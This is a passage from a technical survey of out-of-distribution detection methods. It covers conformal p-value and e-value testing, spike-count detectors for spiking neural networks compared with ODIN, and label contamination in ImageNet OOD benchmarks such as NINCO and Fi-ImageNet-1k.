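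Other methods for combining p-values do fail. Fisher's test checks whether a batch contains any OOD inputs by adding up $-2\log p$ over the batch and raising an alarm if the sum is too large. For familiar inputs, the correlation between any two terms is only $1/(n+2)$, but these correlations add up in a large batch. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, the variance of the sum is about four times what it would be if the p-values were independent. Bates and colleagues calculated that the probability of a false alarm for an entirely familiar batch then rises from 5% to 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, it is above 70%. They also give a corrected version of the test.

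FDR control holds only on average. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, point out that the share of false alarms in a particular batch can be much higher than the target. The guarantee also fails if an analyst tries $\alpha = 0.05$, finds too few OOD inputs and raises it to 0.1. Song, Jin and Candès instead compute an upper bound on the share of false alarms at every threshold, and all these bounds hold simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An analyst can therefore look at the results before choosing a threshold. The method simulates the joint distribution of the p-values for familiar inputs, which depends only on the sizes of the calibration set and the batch, so it needs no further data.

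These methods assume the whole batch is available before anyone acts on it. A robot or camera running continuously has to decide about each input as it arrives, which creates a further problem with repeated alarms.

### Detectors that catch more unfamiliar inputs

A detector can satisfy all these guarantees and still miss most OOD inputs. Researchers have tried to increase the share it catches, called its power, by improving the score, not splitting the data, or using additional information about the inputs.

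iDECODe improves the score. Kaur and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 to recognise how an image had changed after a random rotation, rescaling and shift of its corners. The network's errors tend to be larger on unfamiliar images, so the size of the error can serve as an OOD score. A single transformation gives a noisy result, because an unfamiliar image may happen to produce a small error. iDECODe therefore adds up the errors for several random transformations. It does the same for every calibration image, with new random transformations each time, so the sums remain exchangeable and the guarantee still holds.

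With five transformations instead of one, iDECODe's AUROC rose from 92.9% to 95.7% on SVHN and from 72.6% to 78.0% on CIFAR-100. With 1,000 calibration images, the false-alarm rate was on average within the chosen level. MSP did worse on SVHN (87.9%) but better on CIFAR-100 (83.1%), where iDECODe reached 79.9% even with twenty transformations. The MSP classifier used fixed features from the network that Kaur and colleagues had trained to recognise transformations, so an ordinary classifier might have given different results. On sound recordings, iDECODe averaged 60.1% with twenty transformations and MSP averaged 55.3%, neither far above the 50% expected from guessing.

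Full conformal detection avoids splitting the reference inputs into training and calibration sets. Splitting leaves fewer inputs for training, and Lee and colleagues add that the results depend on which inputs end up in each set. In the simplest version of their method, one scoring model trains on all the familiar reference inputs and all the test inputs together, without labels to tell them apart. The model may overfit, but it overfits familiar test inputs and reference inputs equally, so their scores remain exchangeable. All the reference inputs can therefore be used for both training and calibration.

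More flexible versions train or select a different model for each test input. This can make the p-values depend on one another in ways that break the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee, so Lee and colleagues use e-values instead. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 if the input is familiar, so a large one is evidence that the input is OOD. With $n$ reference inputs and a threshold $T$ computed from the data, an input scoring at least $T$ has the e-value

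$$e = \frac{n+1}{1 + |\{i : s(x_i) \ge T\}|}$$

and any other input has an e-value of 0. The matching rule finds the largest $k$ for which at least $k$ inputs have an e-value of $m/(\alpha k)$ or more. It controls the FDR however the e-values depend on one another. In the invented batch of ten, $T$ is the 49th-highest calibration score, so the first five inputs each have an e-value of 1000/50 = 20. The limit for $k = 5$ is 10/(0.1 × 5), also 20, and the rule flags the same five inputs as before.

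Lee and colleagues tested the simplest version on simulated data with only 150 reference inputs of 50 numbers each. It caught more outliers than the split methods at every signal strength tested. They also used prompts to language models to test a version that selects scoring models. The reference data were 2,000 harmless prompts, and each test batch contained 80 harmless and 20 malicious ones. For each test prompt, this version combined the three most promising of twelve scoring models. It generally caught more malicious prompts than split conformal detection, even when the split method used the scoring model that turned out best in hindsight.

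These gains require more computation, because the method has to train at least one model for every new batch. Lee and colleagues used small models, such as forests of decision trees. Retraining a large image classifier this way would take far more computation. Holding out data for split calibration is also less wasteful when familiar data are plentiful.

*Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2026) uses information about where OOD inputs are likely to occur. Attacks on a computer network, for example, may be concentrated in certain hours. The method divides each p-value by a weight that is larger for high-risk hours, which makes inputs from those hours easier to flag. The inputs are then no longer exchangeable, so the ordinary guarantee doesn't apply.

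To restore a guarantee, the method pairs every test input with a familiar "mirror" input and gives both the same weight. If the test input is also familiar, the two are equally likely to have the lower weighted p-value, so the number of pairs in which the mirror input has the lower value estimates the number of false alarms. Suppose that, below some threshold, the test input has the lower value in 60 pairs and the mirror input in two. The estimated FDR is then (1 + 2)/60, or 5%. The method uses the highest threshold at which this estimate is within the target.

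Sun and colleagues tested the method on recorded network traffic with 1,000 attacks, using a target FDR of 5% and the hour of the day as the additional information. It caught more attacks than a comparable method that ignored the hour. The gain was larger when the attacks were hidden among about 25,000 harmless records than among about 9,000. The method needs as many mirror inputs as test inputs, so in the larger test most of the 30,000 familiar records served as mirrors, leaving between 1,500 and 2,500 each for training and calibration. The hour was unusually informative in these data because the first and last of the nine hours contained no attacks.

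## Spike count patterns compared with ODIN on 24 dataset pairs

Split conformal prediction (SCP) can also set the threshold for spike count patterns, a detector for spiking neural networks with the same abbreviation. Martinez Seras and colleagues compared this detector with ODIN on 24 pairs of datasets, using two types of network. In this section, a high spike-count score means the input is unfamiliar.

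### Spiking neurons

A neuron in an ordinary artificial network outputs a number, such as 0.7. A spiking neuron sends identical pulses over a series of time steps, so much of the information lies in how many it sends. In a common model, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, each neuron has an internal voltage called the membrane potential, $U$. The potential partly fades at every step and rises with the input $I$:

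$$U(t) = \tau \, U(t-1) + I(t)$$

When $U$ exceeds a threshold, the neuron fires and its potential returns to zero. With $\tau = 0.5$ and a threshold of 1, a steady input of 0.6 takes the potential to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the neuron fires every third step, or 6 times in 20 steps. An input of 0.8 makes it fire 10 times. An input of 0.4 never makes it fire, because the potential levels off at 0.8. Such networks use little energy on specialised hardware, since most computation happens only when a pulse arrives.

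### The detector

The detector uses the number of pulses from each neuron in the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. Its developers prepare it after training:

1. They run 1,000 training examples of each class through the network and count the spikes of every neuron in that layer.
2. They group the examples of each class into clusters with similar counts. Sevens with and without a crossbar, for instance, might form two clusters.
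3. They take the median count of each neuron in each cluster, which gives one typical pattern per cluster.

For a new input, the network predicts a class $c$, and the detector compares the input's counts $n_i$ with the typical patterns $m^{(c,j)}$ of that class only. The score is the smallest L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences:

$$S(x) = \min_j \sum_i \left| n_i(x) - m_i^{(c,j)} \right|$$

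Suppose the layer has three neurons and the class "7" has two typical patterns, (12, 3, 0) and (8, 9, 1). A new image of a 7 with counts (11, 4, 0) is at distance 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 from the first pattern and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 from the second. Its score is the smaller distance, 2. An image of a letter that the network also labels "7" has counts (5, 5, 9) and distances 18 and 15, so its score is 15. A threshold of 6 separates the two images.

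Unlike ODIN, the detector needs access to a hidden layer and to labelled training examples.

### Results on small grey images

Martinez Seras and colleagues trained networks on four datasets of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST), cursive Japanese characters (KMNIST) and handwritten letters (Letters). They tested each network on six OOD datasets: the other three training datasets, printed letters in many fonts (notMNIST), handwritten characters from many alphabets (Omniglot) and CIFAR-10 photographs converted to greyscale. They did this with both fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, and convolutional networks, whose neurons respond to small patches of the image.

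Spike counts had a higher AUROC than ODIN in 14 of the 24 pairs for each type of network. The table gives the AUROCs of the fully connected networks in per cent, with spike counts first and ODIN second. It omits the four pairs that involve grey CIFAR-10. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues, 2024) reprinted these figures as a benchmark for a later detector.

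| OOD set | Trained on MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| notMNIST | 99.1 / 64.5 | 98.9 / 61.7 | 96.9 / 67.2 | 98.6 / 58.1 |
| Omniglot | 71.6 / 94.7 | 84.8 / 97.9 | 58.5 / 96.4 | 77.6 / 97.1 |
| MNIST | – | 92.6 / 96.0 | 61.9 / 85.8 | 69.1 / 81.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.2 / 74.0 | – | 75.0 / 76.7 | 86.3 / 71.3 |
| KMNIST | 94.9 / 74.0 | 84.6 / 88.4 | – | 86.3 / 77.6 |
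| Letters | 88.1 / 81.4 | 92.8 / 91.8 | 78.3 / 85.1 | – |

Each detector is ahead in 10 of these 20 pairs. Spike counts are ahead in 14 of all 24, so they must be ahead in all four pairs with grey CIFAR-10. Over the 20 pairs, the average AUROC is 84.4% for spike counts and 81.0% for ODIN, but without notMNIST, ODIN is ahead by 85.6% to 80.8%.

Which method is better depends on the dataset to be detected, and the differences are large in both directions. With the network trained on MNIST, spike counts detect notMNIST almost perfectly while ODIN is not much better than guessing, but ODIN is 23 points better on Omniglot. For all four training sets, spike counts do better on notMNIST and ODIN does better on Omniglot.

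Brightness may largely explain which detector wins. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average pixel is about 0.13 in MNIST, 0.17 in Letters, 0.19 in KMNIST and 0.29 in Fashion-MNIST. notMNIST is brighter than all of these because its print is bold, and Omniglot is darker because its strokes are thin, provided they are drawn in white on black like the rest. In 18 of the 20 pairs, spike counts win if the unfamiliar images are brighter than the training images, and ODIN wins if they are darker. In the other two pairs, the detectors are less than 2 points apart.

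Brightness could plausibly affect the scores of both methods. Bright images make more neurons fire, which increases the L1 distance to any typical pattern. They can also produce large logits, and so a confident softmax. Dark images have the opposite effects. For example, if a class has the typical pattern (3, 1, 0), an image that triggers no spikes has a distance of only 4, so it is accepted as in-distribution under a threshold of 6. Repeating the test with brightness equalised across all datasets would show how much of the result remains.

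This explanation doesn't fully hold for the convolutional networks. In the one trained on KMNIST, spike counts reached only 62.8% on greyscale CIFAR-10, whose images are much brighter, compared with 94.5% for ODIN. In the fully connected network, spike counts outperformed ODIN on the same pair.

One of the large wins may also not be a success. The notMNIST dataset shows the letters A to J, so for a network trained on handwritten letters it contains known classes in a different style. Flagging them is right if the system should only read handwriting. If it should read letters in general, the spike count patterns' AUROC of 98.6% means many false alarms, and ODIN's 58.1% is closer to what users would want.

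### Was the comparison fair to ODIN?

Martinez Seras and colleagues ran ODIN with its temperature scaling but without its input perturbation. The perturbation requires a gradient with respect to the pixels, which is awkward in a spiking network because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the spike counts unchanged, but sometimes abruptly adds or removes a spike. In training, researchers get around this with a surrogate gradient, which replaces the abrupt step with a smooth curve when they compute the weight updates. A surrogate gradient could also supply the perturbation, but these experiments didn't test whether that would help.

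For each pair, the researchers used the temperature that gave ODIN its best result. This favours ODIN, as similar tuning did in its original tests. In many pairs, ODIN's result was identical to that of MSP, so much of the comparison is between spike counts and MSP with an occasional change of temperature.

The networks were also small, and the researchers trained them for only five epochs, or passes through the training data. Krumpl and colleagues found that the ranking of detectors on larger image classifiers depends heavily on which network each detector is paired with, and there is no reason to expect the ranking to be more stable on spiking networks. The results on the 24 pairs are good evidence that spike counts carry useful information about whether an input resembles the training data, but only weak evidence that the detector is better than the full ODIN method.

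### Average ranks and a Bayesian test

Martinez Seras and colleagues also tested whether the overall difference between spike counts and ODIN could be due to chance, and their two analyses seem to disagree. A test of average ranks found no significant difference. In a Bayesian sign test, the probability that spike counts are better was about 80% for one type of network and 90% for the other.

A simplified calculation that counts only wins shows how both can be correct. Spike counts won 14 of 24 pairs, so their average rank against ODIN alone is (14 × 1 + 10 × 2)/24, or 1.42, and ODIN's is 1.58. If each detector had an even chance of winning each pair, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would occur 54% of the time, far above the usual 5% limit for significance.

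The Bayesian calculation starts from the same 14 wins. Let $\theta$ be the share of all comparable pairs that spike counts would win, and assume beforehand that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After 14 wins and 10 losses, $\theta$ follows a Beta(15, 11) distribution, and

$$P(\theta > 0.5) \approx 0.79$$

The same data give a p-value of 0.54 and a Bayesian probability of 79%. The p-value measures how surprising the result would be if the detectors were equally good. The Bayesian figure is the probability of being better by any margin, however small. Someone with no prior opinion would start at 50%, so the data should shift them only modestly.

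Both types of network had 14 wins, so the simplified calculation gives 79% for each and can't account for the published 90%. The discrepancy may arise because some versions of the Bayesian test treat very close results as ties, and these can give different answers for the same number of wins.

Both calculations understate the uncertainty because they assume that the pairs are independent, which they clearly aren't. All 24 results come from only four trained networks of each type, and the outcome depends heavily on the OOD set. In the fully connected networks, spike counts did better on all four pairs with notMNIST and all four with grey CIFAR-10, while ODIN did better on all four with Omniglot and all three with MNIST. Replacing notMNIST with a second set of thin handwritten characters like Omniglot could easily have put ODIN ahead.

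### Heatmaps

For each flagged image, the method also produces a heatmap of the regions that contribute most to the unfamiliarity score. It makes the heatmap by tracing the hidden layer's spike pattern back through the network to the pixels. A person reviewing a flagged digit could see, for example, that the score comes from a stray mark in one corner.

Terres-Escudero and colleagues built a different kind of heatmap for their detector. They look for an internal pattern that is close to a known class but still decodes to an image resembling the input, then subtract that image from the input. Extra marks appear in red and missing parts in blue. They tested the method on digits and Japanese characters after adding squares, stripes or noise, or removing a stripe. The added squares and stripes stood out clearly on the digits, but the maps of the Japanese characters were noisier. The researchers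 judged the maps by eye and kept the clearest examples from a random selection, so the results don't show how often the maps would mislead a reviewer.

### Later detectors for spiking networks

Few researchers have worked on out-of-distribution detection for spiking networks. In a journal version, *A Novel Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2023), Martinez Seras and colleagues extended their tests to recordings from event cameras, whose pixels each record changes in brightness as they happen. *Vmem-φ* (Rana, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) lists only two other earlier lines of work on spiking networks: the detector of Terres-Escudero and colleagues, and a 2025 study by Avramović and colleagues of deeper networks with shortcut connections between layers.

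Terres-Escudero and colleagues changed the training as well as the score. They used the forward-forward algorithm, proposed by Geoffrey Hinton in 2022, which trains each layer separately. They attach a label to every training image, and each layer learns to be active when the label is correct and inactive when it is wrong. To classify a new image, they run the network once with each possible label and choose the label that causes the most activity. In networks trained this way, most neurons respond to only a few classes, so the classes form well-separated clusters.

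Terres-Escudero and colleagues' detector, FF-OoD, measures the distance from a new image's internal pattern to the nearest of many stored patterns. They object to the single central pattern per cluster that Martinez Seras and colleagues had used, because it can lie outside an irregularly shaped cluster. Storing many patterns takes more memory, and the amount grows with the number of classes.

On the 20 pairs in the table above, the better of two spiking versions of FF-OoD averaged an AUROC of 92.3%, compared with 84.4% for spike counts and 81.0% for ODIN. It beat spike counts in 19 pairs but trailed ODIN in five, including three of the four with Omniglot.

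An earlier version of the score had the problem shown by the silent image in the three-neuron example. With KMNIST as the familiar data, its AUROC on Fashion-MNIST was 33.0%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Many unfamiliar images caused almost no activity, and a pattern of zeros was closer to the stored patterns than many familiar images were. The researchers added a rule that gives a high score to any image closer to zero than to the known classes, which raised the AUROC to 77.5%.

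For their comparison with spike counts, Terres-Escudero and colleagues copied the spike count and ODIN figures from the earlier work, whose networks differed in design and training. The gain could therefore come from the new networks, the new score or both. They also left out grey CIFAR-10.

For colour images, the spiking layers received features from an ordinary network already trained on ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 or SVHN as the familiar data, FF-OoD averaged 83.8% over 14 pairs and spike counts 73.7%. The copied figures are even harder to interpret here, because for SVHN against pictures of textures the two detectors have almost the same AUROC (82.3% and 81.2%) but very different AUPRs (17.3% and 92.9%). A difference that large almost certainly means the two groups used different proportions of unfamiliar images or counted different inputs as positive.

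Huang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MorphSNN*, ran spike counts and its rivals on one network, which removes that problem. Their network changes the strength of its internal connections while it processes each input. The sequence of connection strengths serves as a fingerprint, and the OOD score is the distance to the nearest class's average fingerprint. They trained the network on event-camera recordings of hand gestures and measured these AUROCs, in per cent:

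| OOD recordings | Spike counts | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbour | Connection fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 87.2 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Pictures of objects (Caltech101) | 89.5 | 75.6 | 62.4 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Lip movements | 76.0 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

Spike counts did better than MSP and the energy score on both sets of pictures, but worse than either method on lip movements, which were recorded with the same model of camera. But these results come from a simplified version of the detector, which compares average firing rates with a single prototype per class and omits the clusters and medians of the original.

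The scores near 100% also need some caution because, according to the description of the test, the 288 familiar recordings came from the training set. That would make the task easier for all the detectors, and a nearest-neighbour score would mean almost nothing if a recording could be matched with itself. The standard test set for these gestures also contains 288 recordings, so the description may be a mistake.

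Rana and colleagues used membrane potentials, which can distinguish inputs that produce the same spike count. In the leaky neuron described earlier, steady inputs of 0.2 and 0.4 both produce zero spikes, but the membrane potential settles at 0.4 for the first and 0.8 for the second. The network already computes these potentials, so a detector can read them without running the network again.

They tested the idea on a network that finds cars and pedestrians in event-camera recordings of driving, and simulated six kinds of sensor fault. These faults change how known scenes look, so flagging them is a way to check the camera rather than to find new classes. The next table gives the AUROC in per cent for single frames at the most severe level of each fault. The last two columns show the same kind of nearest-neighbour score applied to potentials and to spike counts.

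| Fault | Full membrane detector | Nearest neighbour, potentials | Nearest neighbour, spike counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels stuck at high activity | 100.0 | 93.0 | 97.3 |
| Timing errors | 86.3 | 58.9 | 40.0 |
| Too many or too few events | 93.1 | 38.0 | 34.1 |
| Blocked regions | 96.3 | 49.9 | 45.1 |
| Bursts of false events | 55.1 | 53.9 | 51.8 |
| Brighter and darker swapped | 54.5 | 49.3 | 49.1 |
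| Average | 80.9 | 57.2 | 52.9 |

Spike counts performed close to chance on average. Replacing them with membrane potentials in the same kind of score gained only about 4 points, so the potentials alone explain little of the full detector's lead. Most of the lead comes from how Rana and colleagues process the potentials. Their detector combines three scores, one of which measures how activity is spread across the image. Without that score, and with scores averaged over 64 frames, the AUROC for blocked regions fell from 98.7% to 47.8%. The results in the spike-count column don't come from the method of Martinez Seras and colleagues, which requires a single predicted class per image and so doesn't fit a network that detects several objects at once.

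How easily a fault could be detected had little to do with how much it harmed the network. Swapping brighter and darker was nearly undetectable but reduced the network's performance by only about 4%. Bursts of false events were almost as hard to detect in a single frame, but they reduced the network's average precision, a combined measure of how well it finds and labels objects, from 0.341 to 0.003. Averaging the scores over 64 frames raised the AUROC for these bursts to 89.2%, but 64 frames take 3.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 44 metres.

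## ImageNet tests: mislabelled test images and hard unfamiliar objects

One of the OOD sets in the spike count experiments, notMNIST, contained letters that the network had already been trained on in handwritten form. Tests on ImageNet have the same problem on a larger scale. There are 1,000 known classes, so a photograph chosen as unfamiliar often shows an object from one of them. A detector that accepts the photograph is right, but it is scored as missing an OOD image.

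### How familiar objects get into OOD sets

Researchers usually build an OOD set for ImageNet by choosing classes outside its 1,000 and taking images of them from another collection. Some use a whole dataset made for another purpose, such as Places, a collection of scenes.

An OOD class can overlap with an ImageNet class even when their names differ. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, point out that one OOD set has a class "pastry dough", although "dough" is an ImageNet class. Researchers can look for such cases in WordNet, the lexical database from which ImageNet took its class names, because it arranges nouns in a hierarchy. But WordNet does not place "cattle" under "herbivore", so an automatic check would not exclude pictures of cows. Classes with different meanings can also look alike in photographs. Nearly every photograph labelled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver wearing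 one, and "scuba diver" is an ImageNet class.

Known objects also appear by chance in pictures of something else. A street scene may contain a minivan, which is an ImageNet class too.

Overlap also occurs when ImageNet supplies the supposedly unfamiliar images. In *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024) ran a classifier trained on Places on ImageNet photographs. It labelled an alp "mountain" and a mountain tent "campsite". Both answers are acceptable, yet the usual test treats every ImageNet class without an exact counterpart in Places as unfamiliar. Recalcati and colleagues conclude that knowing which dataset an image comes from is not enough to determine whether it is OOD.

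### Cleaning eleven OOD sets

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) inspected samples of commonly used OOD sets and found that in some sets, more than half of the images contained an object from an ImageNet class. They took 400 images from each of 11 sets, cleaned these samples and released them. They also built a new set, NINCO ("no ImageNet class objects"), and checked every image in it.

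*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the cleaning changes the results. It uses EVA02-L, a large and accurate ImageNet classifier, and takes the best of 21 post-hoc detectors for each set. The table shows eight of the 11 sets.

| OOD set | Images kept out of 400 | FPR95, full set | FPR95, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants (iNaturalist) | 383 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
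| Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 368 | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| ImageNet-O | 309 | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| Textures | 288 | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-hard | 208 | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 172 | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| Places | 153 | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| SSB-easy | 151 | 30.0% | 7.3% |

Cleaning reduced the mean FPR95 over all 11 sets from 22.6% to 12.2%, removing nearly half of the apparent misses. SSB-easy had looked harder than Textures but was slightly easier after cleaning.

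For Textures, the same detector gave both figures, so we can estimate how it treated the familiar objects. It wrongly accepted 9.7% of the clean images, which make up 72% of the sample. To reach 21.2% overall, it must have accepted about half of the other 28%, which show familiar objects. It was right to accept them, but counting them as errors more than doubled its FPR95.

Contamination also limits how well a detector can score. If 30% of an OOD set is ordinary pictures of known objects, a detector that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts 95% of the familiar ones would still have an FPR95 of 28.5%. A classifier that recognises more of the known objects could even get a worse result.

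The cleaned figures are less precise than the full ones because they use fewer images. Only 151 remain in SSB-easy, so the standard error of its FPR95 is about 2 percentage points. Choosing the best of 21 detectors after seeing the results also makes every figure in the table somewhat optimistic. Neither effect is large enough to explain a drop from 30.0% to 7.3%.

### The clue in a different source

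Even a clean OOD set can be too easy if its photographs come from another collection, because a detector can respond to differences in cropping, sharpness or style, just as it can respond to the resizing artefacts in some of ODIN's original test images.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky demonstrated this with a photograph of an ostrich, which is an ImageNet class. ViM, the detector that adds an extra "none of the above" logit, ranked the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of a set of truly unfamiliar images. After they zoomed in on the bird, that figure fell to 61.6%, although the classifier still classified it as an ostrich with 98% probability.

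They also ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights, which have no familiar classes. A detector that responds only to what a network has learned should perform at chance on these, but the detectors tended to rank blurry photographs as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar.

To reduce the influence of the image source, they built a set of 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that contains ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They removed every class above or below one of those 1,000 in the WordNet hierarchy, all living things, and classes that people cannot reliably tell apart by eye, such as violas and violins. Then they compared nine detectors on 13 networks. On OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, the best detector's average AUROC was 5.5 points higher than MSP's, but on the new set no detector beat MSP by as much as 1 point.

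### Building Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues took their unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set, whose 50,000 labelled images normally serve as the familiar data. This is possible because many of the labels are wrong. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the whole set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect and that some images showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

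The relabelling left 2,597 images without a class. The annotators had marked 474 as "no ImageNet class" and 2,123 as "uncertain". Rozumnyi and colleagues examined all of them in three stages:

1. Two annotators judged each image independently. They had a description from the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of known classes that the object might be confused with. They marked the image as outside the 1,000 classes, inside them or ambiguous, and had to name any object they placed outside.
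2. If the two verdicts agreed, the decision was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them to review the image. Without full agreement among the three, it counted as ambiguous.

This left 655 unfamiliar images showing 522 different things. Another 962 images contained a known object, and 980 remained ambiguous. The earlier annotators had marked 474 images as "no ImageNet class", but 197 of these contained one, which shows that the judgement is hard even for trained people.

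More than half of the 655 images show something closely related to the class in the original label. One is a black-footed cat labelled "lynx", and another is a diesel locomotive labelled "electric locomotive". The rest have labels less closely related to what they show, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

All of these images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot separate the two groups by recognising a different source. Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge that some differences in appearance may remain, because a black-footed cat might live in a different landscape from a lynx. But these differences come from the subject of the photograph rather than from how the dataset was assembled.

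### Results with 21 detectors

Rozumnyi and colleagues combined the 21 detectors with eight classifiers that had learned ImageNet's classes from labelled images. The lowest FPR95 of the 168 combinations was 64.4%, so even the best one accepted almost two thirds of the unfamiliar images. That combination's classifier was a single layer trained on the features of DINOv3-7B, a very large network that had learned from unlabelled images. Its detector was relative Mahalanobis++, which rescales all feature vectors to the same length before computing the relative Mahalanobis score.

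The next table gives the best FPR95 for three of the classifiers on this set and on two others with few or no known objects.

| Classifier | NINCO | ImageNet-OOD | Fi-ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.4% | 64.1% | 80.2% |
| EVA02-L | 16.9% | 18.8% | 65.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 18.1% | 38.4% | 64.4% |

Newer classifiers cut the miss rate on NINCO from 59.4% to 16.9%, but helped much less on Fi-ImageNet-1k. None of the 22 additional classifiers tested improved on 64.4%. With 655 images, the standard error is about 1.9 points, so EVA02-L and DINOv3-7B are effectively tied.

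Fi-ImageNet-1k looks less exceptional by AUROC. EVA02-L reached 84.2% on it and 83.3% on IN1k-OOD, the hardest of the 11 older sets before cleaning. The unfamiliar images in Fi-ImageNet-1k therefore tend to score lower than familiar ones, but most still score above the FPR95 threshold.

### Scoring against a list of outside labels

The paper's abstract gives a lower limit of 51%, not 64%, because it also covers vision-language models, which learn from captioned images. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, a text encoder does the same for a phrase, and training makes the two lists similar when the picture and phrase belong together. To classify a picture, the model chooses the known class whose name is most similar to it by this measure. It needs no further training on ImageNet.

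Since the classes are only words, a developer can add others. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, used this to build a detector called NegLabel. It compares each image with the $K$ known class names and with $M$ negative labels, which are names of things outside the known classes. If $a_k$ is the similarity to known name $k$, and $b_m$ the similarity to negative label $m$, the score is

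$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{a_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{a_k/\tau} + \sum_{m=1}^{M} e^{b_m/\tau}}$$

A high score means the image is familiar. The similarities differ only slightly from one name to another, so a low temperature, $\tau = 0.01$, magnifies the differences. ODIN uses a high temperature instead.

The detector's result depends on whether its list of negative labels contains a name that fits the image. Suppose a photograph of a black-footed cat has a similarity of 0.30 to "lynx", its closest known class, and 0.32 to the negative label "black-footed cat". If we ignore all other names, the score is $e^{30}/(e^{30}+e^{32})$, or 0.12, and the detector flags the image. If the only negative label is "teapot", with a similarity of 0.10, the score is almost exactly 1 and the detector accepts the image.

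Jiang and colleagues used 10,000 nouns and adjectives from WordNet as negative labels. They chose the words furthest in meaning from the known classes, because negative labels that also match familiar images cause false alarms. With the vision-language model CLIP, they reached an FPR95 of 25.4% on an older ImageNet benchmark.

Words far from every known class do little to help recognise an unfamiliar object that is closely related to one. Rozumnyi and colleagues therefore asked GPT-5.4 for 20 things that are easily confused with each ImageNet class but lie outside all 1,000, which produced about 19,600 negative labels. The table gives the average FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k across eight vision-language models and the FPR95 of the best one, SigLIP2-g. EOE, an earlier method, asks a language model for a single list of unfamiliar categories for the whole dataset.

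| Negative labels | Mean of eight models | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| WordNet words far from known classes | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| EOE, 500 categories | 70.2% | 64.6% |
| Near relatives from GPT-5.4 | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| WordNet words and near relatives | 58.8% | 51.2% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 13.8% | 6.0% |

The limit of 51% comes from SigLIP2-g with the near relatives from GPT-5.4, with or without the WordNet words. The last row shows that the models can distinguish most of these objects once they have the right words, but its method is not a usable detector because it requires knowing in advance what will appear.

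GPT-5.4 also gave descriptions to the annotators who named the unfamiliar objects. Its list of near relatives may therefore match their names better than it would match names chosen without its help, so 51% could be slightly optimistic.

Longer lists can perform worse. When Rozumnyi and colleagues merged ten lists from GPT-5.4, giving about 74 near relatives per class, the mean FPR95 rose to 60.9%. The best list also depends on the unfamiliar images. On the plants from iNaturalist, the mean FPR95 was 1.2% with the WordNet words and 40.4% with the near relatives. *NegAS* (2026), a method for programs that locate objects in images, also gets negative labels from a language model but keeps those least similar to the known classes. Judging by the Fi-ImageNet-1k results, that choice should work better for plainly different objects than for near relatives. All these methods also rely on unfamiliar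 things having names that the text encoder represents well, which is more plausible for locomotives than for tissue samples.

### ODIN on ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors, but not ODIN. The closest substitute among them is the highest logit, which resembles ODIN without the perturbation. Its FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k ranged from 67.8% to 87.0% across the eight classifiers. This gives a rough idea of ODIN's performance, but other studies have tested ODIN directly on ImageNet classifiers.

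Srivastava, Jain and Thigle (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O*, tested ODIN on 2,000 images from 200 unfamiliar classes. Its best AUROC was 82.2%, with a 152-layer ResNet, a temperature of 100 and a perturbation of 0.0024. Its lowest "FPR95" was 76.9%, with another network and no perturbation. The paper treats OOD images as positive, so its FPR95 is a false-alarm rate and isn't comparable with the miss rates above.

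ODIN did better than MSP in this study, but the test favoured ODIN in two ways. Its settings were chosen using OOD data, and ImageNet-O consists of images selected because a ResNet-50 gave them a high probability for some known class, which makes the set hard for MSP by design. When cleaning their sample of 400 ImageNet-O images, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein removed 91.

Recalcati and colleagues ran ODIN on their Places classifier. With ImageNet photographs as the unfamiliar data, AUROC was 64.4% for MSP, 69.8% for temperature scaling alone and 65.7% for full ODIN. Temperature scaling alone scored highest and MSP lowest in all seven of their tests. This is evidence that the perturbation can cancel much of the benefit of the temperature, and it is more direct than the OpenOOD results. However, the best AUROC on ImageNet-O was obtained with a perturbation.

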